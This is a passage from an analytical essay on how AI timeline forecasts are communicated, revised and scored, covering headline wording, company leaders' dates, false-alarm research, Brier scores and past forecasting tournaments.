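Accounting for the missing condition can also reverse the heading's claim. If the first milestone has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that prevents it, the overall chance is 48%, which is below even odds. Lifland and colleagues wrote the post partly to call for a pause. If they succeed, their heading will be wrong, and people may remember it as a false alarm.

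They later added the subtitle "Our timelines have shortened", which is accurate but doesn't correct any of this. They could have used the heading "We Now Think AI Will Probably Take Over AI Research in 2027", which is one word longer, and stated the condition in the subtitle.

Nine days after the update, Defense One ran its headline that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year", and its sister site Nextgov repeated it. The headline includes the hedge "may" but no condition, and its opening quotation, "I was seriously wrong", makes a change of forecast sound like an admission of fault.

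A Chinese story, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), described the forecast more accurately than the forecasters' own heading did. Its headline, which translates roughly as "Former OpenAI researcher changes his tune: a super AI researcher may come next year", names the right milestone. The article keeps the condition about a slowdown and explains that three of the group's methods gave dates more than a year apart. It also warns that METR was guessing about AI's share of the speed-up at Anthropic, and that outsiders can check much less of this than of the rise in benchmark scores.

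The Information's headline *Anthropic, Others Warn of AI Acceleration* gives no date, so it can't turn out to be early or late. But readers can't learn from it how soon they might need to act.

Even a careful critic shortened the forecast. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, correctly quoted the range of 35% to 65% and then wrote, "In short, they predict superintelligence in 2027." Someone who gave superintelligence in 2027 a 40% chance could agree with Tadepalli's title and still belong to the group he was criticising. His main objection is a good one, though. METR studied how quickly AI is taking over AI research, so its findings shouldn't sway people who expect AI to stall afterwards for lack of data from other kinds of work. The evidence therefore supports the forecast about AI researchers better than the one about all white-collar work.

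Four days before the update, Ajeya Cotra included a condition in a subtitle: "If acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year." That period is as alarming as the year named in the AI Futures heading, but the condition makes clear that the subtitle is not a firm prediction.

### Dates from company leaders

A date given by the head of an AI company may be a forecast, a target for the staff or an advertisement. In March 2024 Elon Musk wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That October, Sam Altman said that OpenAI aimed to have an AI with the skills of a research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028.

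Altman presented his dates as goals and said that OpenAI might totally fail to meet them. Amodei made a forecast but didn't say whose code he meant, so he and his critics could both be right about the facts. In October 2025 he maintained that it had come true at Anthropic and several companies it worked with, while critics pointed to the many programmers elsewhere who still wrote most of their own code. By April 2025 the heads of three companies had all predicted AGI within five years. That prediction has the same weakness, since a leader can choose the definition of AGI when the deadline comes.

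An early date for AGI is valuable to a company that needs investors. Suppose AGI would be worth $1 trillion to the company that built it, and investors discount future money by 15% a year. The prospect is worth about $756 billion today if they expect AGI in two years, and about $247 billion if they expect it in ten. A leader who persuades them of the earlier date triples that value without improving the technology. Early dates also help convince governments that a rival country is close behind.

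Company leaders also have reasons to avoid definite dates, especially in legal documents. Before its stock-market listing, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically faster progress because of AI. Cotra thought it had already met that threshold. A company can be sued for misleading investors, so lawyers have good reason to choose wording like "may imminently", which is defensible whether the company crosses the threshold next week or never.

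None of this shows that a leader's date is wrong, and leaders see unreleased models before anyone else. But readers should ask whether the leader would lose anything if the date passed and the prediction had not come true.

### What a vivid warning gains

Kokotajlo and colleagues said they wrote *AI 2027* as a concrete story because claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague". It reached people who probably wouldn't have read a table of probabilities. In May 2025 JD Vance, the American vice-president, said in an interview that he had read it.

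A story also helps people plan. A minister who hears "28% this presidential term" may not know what to do, but can ask what the government would do if an AI company automated its research next summer. A story can be useful in this way even if it is unlikely. Mowshowitz proposes two tests that use the 2027 date without assuming it is right. By these tests, a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, or if it depends on a 2027 arrival and has no fallback.

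Blunt warnings can work when the danger is close. On August 28, 2005, the day before Hurricane Katrina struck, the National Weather Service's office near New Orleans warned that most of the area would be uninhabitable for weeks. The Weather Service later concluded that the stark wording had helped officials evacuate people. The forecasters could see the storm, had watched many others, and would know within a day whether they were right. People warning about superintelligence have no comparable grounds for leaving out their uncertainty.

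A good story can also make an event seem more likely than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. A suspension with an invasion can't be more likely than a suspension with or without one, but the average estimates were 0.47% for the two events together and 0.14% for the suspension alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine. A scenario such as *AI 2027* contains dozens of such details, which make the story more convincing even though each one makes that exact story less likely.

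Predicting an earlier date may raise public concern less than campaigners hope. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, Americans who read that AI would replace many workers by 2026 were generally no more concerned than those who read that it would do so by 2060.

### What happens after a false alarm

Critics of dated warnings fear that false alarms will lead people to ignore later warnings. The best evidence comes from tornadoes, because American forecasters issue thousands of warnings and roughly three in four are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties across areas. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a tornado would be expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more, other things being equal.

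The effect is large, but it doesn't mean that people ignore later warnings. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter interviewed South Carolina residents after two hurricanes in 1996 prompted evacuations and then hit elsewhere. Few gave the earlier false alarm as a reason for staying home the second time.

An experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, suggests that warnings work better when they include a probability. Participants decided each night whether to pay for salting a town's roads, with advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference to whether people followed the advice. Adding the probability of freezing made them more likely to follow it and improved their decisions. People who have been told the chance of freezing is 30% have less reason to feel deceived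 when the roads stay clear.

Sarah Jenkins, Adam Harris and Murray Lark found something similar for forecasts that seem to have failed. In *When unlikely outcomes occur* (2019), they told people that an expert had called an event unlikely, then told them that the event had happened. The expert lost less credibility after giving a number than after using only words.

Predictions of climate disaster are closer to AI warnings, because they concern the whole world and often name a year. In *Apocalypse now?*, David Rode and Paul Fischbeck (2021) collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates for 48 of them had passed without the catastrophe, though the planet had kept warming. Rode and Fischbeck worry that such failures damage the credibility of climate science, but their count doesn't measure how much trust anyone lost.

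These results carry over to AI only in part. People in Oklahoma get many tornado warnings from one agency and soon find out what happened, whereas AI warnings come from dozens of people, each with a different date and event. The public may blame all of them when one of them is wrong. A false tornado alarm is also no evidence about next month's storms, while a 2027 without major AI advances would be some evidence that AI is progressing more slowly than the AI Futures Project thought. And people may react differently to a warning about extinction, because they can't take shelter from it.

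False alarms are also a normal result of sensible warnings. If a precaution costs a tenth of the damage it would prevent, it is worth taking whenever the chance of damage is above 10%. A forecaster would therefore be right to warn people every time the chance was 20%, even though four out of five warnings would be false alarms. The same applies to the November update. By the forecasters' own numbers, there is a 35% to 65% chance that 2027 will end without AI that can do all white-collar work, even if nobody slows it down. Those odds appear below the update's heading, so people who read only the heading miss them.

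### When each form is fair

A simplified warning is fair when a reader who sees nothing else comes away with roughly the belief that the speaker holds. That requires different things of each form:

| Form | Fair to readers if |
|---|---|
| Clock | The people who set it explain beside the clock face what midnight means and that the minutes are not time or probability. They move it back when things improve. |
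| Flat warning | The speaker is close to certain, and the condition is in the same sentence. Someone at 60% should say "probably". |
| Year in a title | The speaker thinks the event more likely than not by then, after allowing for a slowdown. If the year is only the most likely one or an early case, the cover or first screen says so and gives the probability. |
| Company leader's date | The leader defines the event, says whether the date is a forecast or a target, and discloses any financial interest in it. |

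*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* almost meets the test for a flat warning, because its authors are nearly certain and the title includes the main condition. *AI 2027* only partly meets the test for a year in a title, because the note its authors later added gives 2027 as the most likely year but no probability.

Anyone who puts a year in a title could also publish, alongside the warning, the paragraph they would run if the year passed without the predicted event. For the November update, it might read: "We gave this about an even chance. It didn't happen, so we now think progress is somewhat slower than we had thought, and here is our new estimate." The paragraph would take up little of readers' attention, and they would be less likely to mistake the later correction for an excuse.

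## Revising a forecast in public and scoring it

A forecaster who follows AI closely and never changes a date is probably ignoring the news. Changing a date is a fault only if the forecaster should have anticipated the change. Readers still tend to take a new date as an admission that the old one was a mistake, as they did when newspapers reported later dates from the *AI 2027* forecasters.

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, and expects the next year's evidence to either raise that to 40% or lower it to 10%. To be consistent, the forecaster must think the drop is twice as likely as the rise, because a two-thirds chance of 10% and a one-third chance of 40% average to 20%. A forecaster who thought the two equally likely would expect to be at 25% in a year, and should forecast 25% now.

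Median dates, by contrast, move later whenever nothing happens. Suppose a forecaster in January 2027 has a median of January 2032 and the wider of the two spreads described earlier. If 2027 and 2028 pass without human-level AI or any other news, the median moves 15 months later, to about April 2033, even though the forecaster hasn't changed their mind about anything.

### Kokotajlo's dates since 2018

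Daniel Kokotajlo has one of the longest public records of any AI forecaster. The AI Futures Project collected his median forecasts for AGI up to January 2026. The last two rows are based on the group's later updates.

| When he made the forecast | Median for AGI | Note |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | A guess based on his 30% chance by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | A guess based on his 40% chance by 2040 |
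| November 2020 | 2030 | For a "point of no return", not AGI itself |
| August 2021 | 2029 | |
| December 2022 | 2027 | |
| February 2025 | 2028 | A colleague's argument about what benchmarks leave out |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | After a conversation with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | Faster progress in AI coding |
| November 2026 | Late 2027 or 2028 | Based on the group's 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |

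The first two rows are rough, and the rows don't all forecast the same milestone, so the fall from 2070 to 2030 is less exact than it looks. From November 2020 on, the medians stay within about four years of each other.

Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was about four and a half years away in December 2022 and about five years away in January 2026. Much of the delay in the forecast date comes from time passing without AGI. With the wide spread in the example above, three years without AGI would by themselves move a median of mid-2027 to early 2030, so less than a year of the delay would be due to disappointing news. With a narrower spread, more of the delay would be due to such news, and Kokotajlo's spread in 2022 may have been narrower.

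The dates then moved earlier by two or three years during 2026. Kokotajlo's 80% range in early 2026 ran from 2027 to some time after 2050, so the median moved within a range he had already published. The swings are a good reason not to treat any one of his medians as accurate to within a year or two when making plans.

The size of a forecaster's revisions also gives a rough check for overreaction. If a probability starts at *p* and the forecaster uses evidence well, the squares of all its later changes should add up, on average, to *p* × (1 − *p*) by the time the answer is known. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave AI that matches top experts a 23% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, so his total should average about 0.18. A jump to 50%, the middle of the group's November range, would add 0.27² = 0.07, about two-fifths of the expected total, in three months. That is a large share, but the rule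 describes an average, so a single question can't violate it.

Observers disagreed about what was wrong with the November revisions. Mowshowitz thought many forecasters were belatedly correcting a failure to update earlier in the year, while Tadepalli thought they were moving too quickly and in only one direction. Tadepalli had earlier used a figure of 7x for how much AI sped up Anthropic's researchers, then worked out that at 7x the company would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was to give up 40% of their colleagues, or 30% of their team's computing power, to keep the newest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculated that this implied a speed-up of about 1.3x.

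The comparison isn't quite fair, because GPT-5.2 was already useful and the 1.3x leaves out whatever it contributed. Tadepalli's other point is harder to answer. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but not faster growth in the compute used for experiments. According to a model by Greenblatt, if experiment compute had grown at twice its usual rate, that alone could have sped up progress by 1.24x. A forecaster who made a large revision because of METR's report should be able to say how much of it they would undo in light of this point.

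### Publishing the change

The AI Futures Project's April 2026 update is a good example of a public revision. It gave old and new medians for the same milestone, the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The update then listed the reasons. METR had revised its time horizon measurements, newer models had continued the fast trend, and Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He had also lowered the time horizon he required for the milestone from three years to one.

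The update could also have said how much each reason mattered. The lower requirement accounts for about six months, or roughly a third, of the change in Kokotajlo's date. Those six months came from a new opinion about what the milestone needs, so a reader who doesn't share that opinion can leave them out and keep the rest of the change.

The size of the shift is harder to work out from the November update. Lifland and colleagues opened it by comparing Kokotajlo's earlier 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 with a new forecast that one would "likely" arrive in 2027. Readers have to convert both forecasts to medians to see that the shift is at least a year.

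It also helps to distinguish new evidence from corrections to the forecaster's method. Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because METR had found that AI slowed some programmers down and partly because the group had corrected its model. Revising a forecast on new evidence is ordinary learning, but a correction to the model should also make readers trust the method a little less. Forecasters do best to write down their reasons at the time. Lifland moved his median from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024 and has since forgotten why, though he suspects that spending time around people with earlier forecasts influenced him.

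Greenblatt's own revision that August was also useful because he compared events with what he had thought might happen. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), he recalled seeing reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by then. That hadn't happened. Time horizons were doubling about every 135 days, compared with 210 days historically, so progress was faster than usual but without the large jumps he had considered possible. Readers can therefore see what evidence would have moved his forecast the other way.

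A public revision therefore needs:

- the old and new figures for the same milestone, the same statistic and the same conditions;
- the size of the change;
- the evidence, with a rough share of the change for each piece;
- any errors the forecaster has fixed;
- what would reverse it.

### Erdil's 20% and Kokotajlo's 60%

Scoring requires two people to give different chances to the same event. Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, came close to doing this on their November 2026 podcast. According to Patel's summary, Erdil gave an intelligence explosion before 2029 about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%.

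Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself on a fixed supply of chips and data. If it can, each better model finds better methods, and ten years of progress might fit into six months. Erdil doesn't think the evidence is strong enough to give this a high probability. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. Erdil has revised his forecasts too. In 2025 Patel introduced him on the Dwarkesh Podcast as someone whose timelines ran to 2045 or later and who didn't find an intelligence explosion plausible.

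Erdil and Kokotajlo would have to agree on a precise question before anyone could score their forecasts. On the recording, Erdil said 10% to 20% "over the next three years", which runs to November 2029, almost a year past the date in Patel's summary. Kokotajlo's warning about losing control applied only if nobody substantially slowed the AI companies down, so they would have to decide whether to include that condition. They would also need a judge. Suppose they choose the end of 2028, with no condition, and take Kokotajlo's "more than 50%" to mean 60%.

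The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil, 20% | (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |
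| Kokotajlo, 60% | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |

Because the score squares the gap between forecast and outcome, forecasters can expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. If Erdil believes 20% and says so, he should expect a score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. If he said 0% to sound more decisive, he should expect to score 0 four times in five and 1 the rest of the time, for a worse average of 0.20.

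Scores also depend on the question. Even if 60% is exactly right, Kokotajlo should expect a score of 0.24, because an event with that probability is hard to predict. His score shouldn't be compared with someone's 0.05 on an easy question, such as whether the sun will rise.

The result won't come close to proving which man is the better guide, whether or not the explosion comes. Consider a reader who starts out trusting them equally and treats their probabilities as rival theories. If the explosion comes, the reader should put 75% on Kokotajlo being the better guide, because he gave it three times the probability that Erdil did. If it doesn't come, the reader should put 67% on Erdil, because he gave that outcome 80% and Kokotajlo gave it 40%. Reaching 95% would take three such independent questions in a row that went Kokotajlo's way, or five that went Erdil's.

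People will probably treat the result as decisive. If the event Kokotajlo forecast hasn't happened by the end of 2028, somebody will write that he was wrong, although he had given a 40% chance that it wouldn't happen by then.

A longer record also makes it possible to check calibration, but good calibration isn't enough. If 50 of 100 days are wet, a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. Their Brier score is 0.25. A second forecaster says 80% on 50 of the days, 40 of which are wet, and 20% on the other 50, 10 of which are wet. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but has a better Brier score of 0.16.

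*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives scores from past forecasting tournaments of 0.146 for superforecasters' combined forecasts and 0.195 for those of ordinary participants. It also points out how narrow the questions had to be, such as whether a country would enter a recession within a year. (Brier's original formula gives twice the figures in the table above, so it is worth checking which version a tournament used.)

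### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced forecasts about AI that can now be scored. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it over four months in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, who worked in teams and won prizes for accuracy and for good written arguments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that were resolved first. Four of them were about AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

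| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were less accurate than the experts. If the four questions were independent, the experts' forecasts fitted the results about 65 times better. But all four resolved in the same direction for much the same reason, the rapid improvement of language models. If they are counted as a single surprise, the experts' forecasts fitted only about two and a half times better. The right figure is between the two, and probably nearer the lower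 one.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million, so the participants didn't underestimate technology in general. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Although they had spent four months on the subject, neither group beat a simple forecast that every trend would continue.

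A smaller project found the same thing about AI. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023, and both machine-learning researchers and superforecasters guessed too low. By the second year the researchers had improved their calibration, but the superforecasters kept underestimating.

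### *AI 2027* against events

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo scored their own forecast, *AI 2027*. For each measurable prediction about 2025, they calculated the pace of real progress relative to the scenario, where 100% means that progress kept up with it. The overall result was about 65%, so a year of progress in the scenario took about 18 months in reality. In July, with more data, they raised this to about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70% to 90%.

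The individual results varied widely. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the story had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. A company reached a $500 billion valuation in October 2025, four months later than predicted.

The total also depends on the scorers' choices. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, which Lifland and Kokotajlo reported but considered a worse guide. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 66% of the pace on the forecasters' original graph, or 104% of the pace their model should have shown without an error in that graph. An outside scorer would surely use the graph that readers saw. Lifland and Kokotajlo deserve credit for publishing both figures and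 a spreadsheet of every prediction.

Kokotajlo and colleagues have said that 2027 was only their most likely year, so a pace of 65% or 75% of the story's is not necessarily a bad result. In the story, AI passes human level around the middle of 2027, 27 months after publication. Kokotajlo's median at the time was 2028, about 39 months away, which implies a pace of around 70% of the story's. Lifland's median of 2031 implies about 36%. Progress so far has therefore almost exactly matched the pace implied by Kokotajlo's median and has been about twice as fast as the pace implied by Lifland's.

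This assumes a steady pace, which may not hold. Lifland and colleagues calculated in November that, if METR was right about Anthropic, AI's speed-up of AI research was five months ahead of the story.

### Testing Todd's comparison

Todd's October 2026 comparison, which included his own forecasts, found that nearly everyone except company leaders had expected slower progress. These are some of his examples:

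| Measure | Whose forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
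| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Effect on growth and employment | Most forecasters | No large effect yet | No large effect yet |

His own worst miss was in mathematics, where he had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems by December 2027. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them in September 2026.

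Todd may have chosen which forecasts to show after he knew how they had turned out. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote the panel's questions in advance, which limits how selective he could be, but test scores and revenue are also where AI has done best. Other choices would have given a more mixed picture. In a separate survey about 2025, people expected AI to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. *AI 2027* forecast faster progress than occurred on most of its measures. Anyone who forecast a visible jump in economic growth or unemployment by now was too early, as Todd says himself.

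The misses aren't independent, either, because one wrong guess about the trend and one about the scale could produce many low forecasts. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued. He also read test scores on the wrong scale. On a steady trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same kind of step as a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it as equivalent to a rise from 10% to 12%.

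Even so, Todd's main finding holds. He did not choose the questions in the 2022 tournament or Steinhardt's project, and both show the same error, with superforecasters again underestimating progress the most. People have underestimated how quickly AI improves at tasks that can be scored, but there is much less evidence that they have underestimated how quickly it changes the economy.

Todd is too generous when he calls the company leaders only a little too optimistic. By his own account, what they expected within six months could take 18, three times as long. By comparison, the *AI 2027* story, which he also counts as fast, has been running about a third late. Leaders also rarely give probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for their forecasts.

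### When there will be no answer

Some forecasts can't be scored at all, or not in time to be useful. Extinction is the clearest case, because nobody would be left to score the forecast if it happened, and survival is weak evidence about which forecaster to trust. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance of human extinction by 2036 and another gives 1%. If humanity survives through 2036, a reader who trusted them equally should raise their confidence in the second forecaster only from 50% to 52%.

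Conditional forecasts can also be hard to score. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows development down. If nobody does, the forecast can be checked in November 2027. But if companies agree to a pause in the spring, perhaps because of warnings like his, it can't be scored. And if they slow down slightly, his supporters and critics will argue about whether the condition was met. A forecaster can prevent that argument by defining the condition in advance, for example as "no agreement that stops a leading company from training a larger model for six months".

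The best substitute is a nearer question on which the two sides disagree. Erdil predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and that robots will fold laundry at about human speed. Both predictions are easy to check, but Kokotajlo would presumably make them too, so the results wouldn't help us judge between the two forecasters. A better question would be whether METR, on a second visit to Anthropic in late 2027, finds that AI alone has tripled the pace of progress. Kokotajlo should think that much more likely than Erdil does.

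A good record on near-term questions may be weak evidence of accuracy on distant ones. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the first 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The smaller AI disasters that the AIRO dashboard counts are more closely related to the subject, but they don't involve the systems people fear most.

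The tournament's next answers are due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will have said by then that AGI exists. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts gave it 9%, though only five of those experts answered. A reader who trusted the two groups equally should put 90% of their trust in the experts if Bostrom says yes, and 52% in the superforecasters if he doesn't.

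The organisers used reciprocal scoring for the most distant questions, which rewards people for predicting what another group of careful forecasters will say. This gives participants a reason to think hard about the year 2100 before the outcomes are known, but it can't detect a mistake that both groups make.

Inconsistent forecasts can be spotted without waiting for the outcome. Hadshar reports that, after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The same group gave a 3% chance of this happening before 2100. The second period includes the first, so at least some of them had made a mistake.
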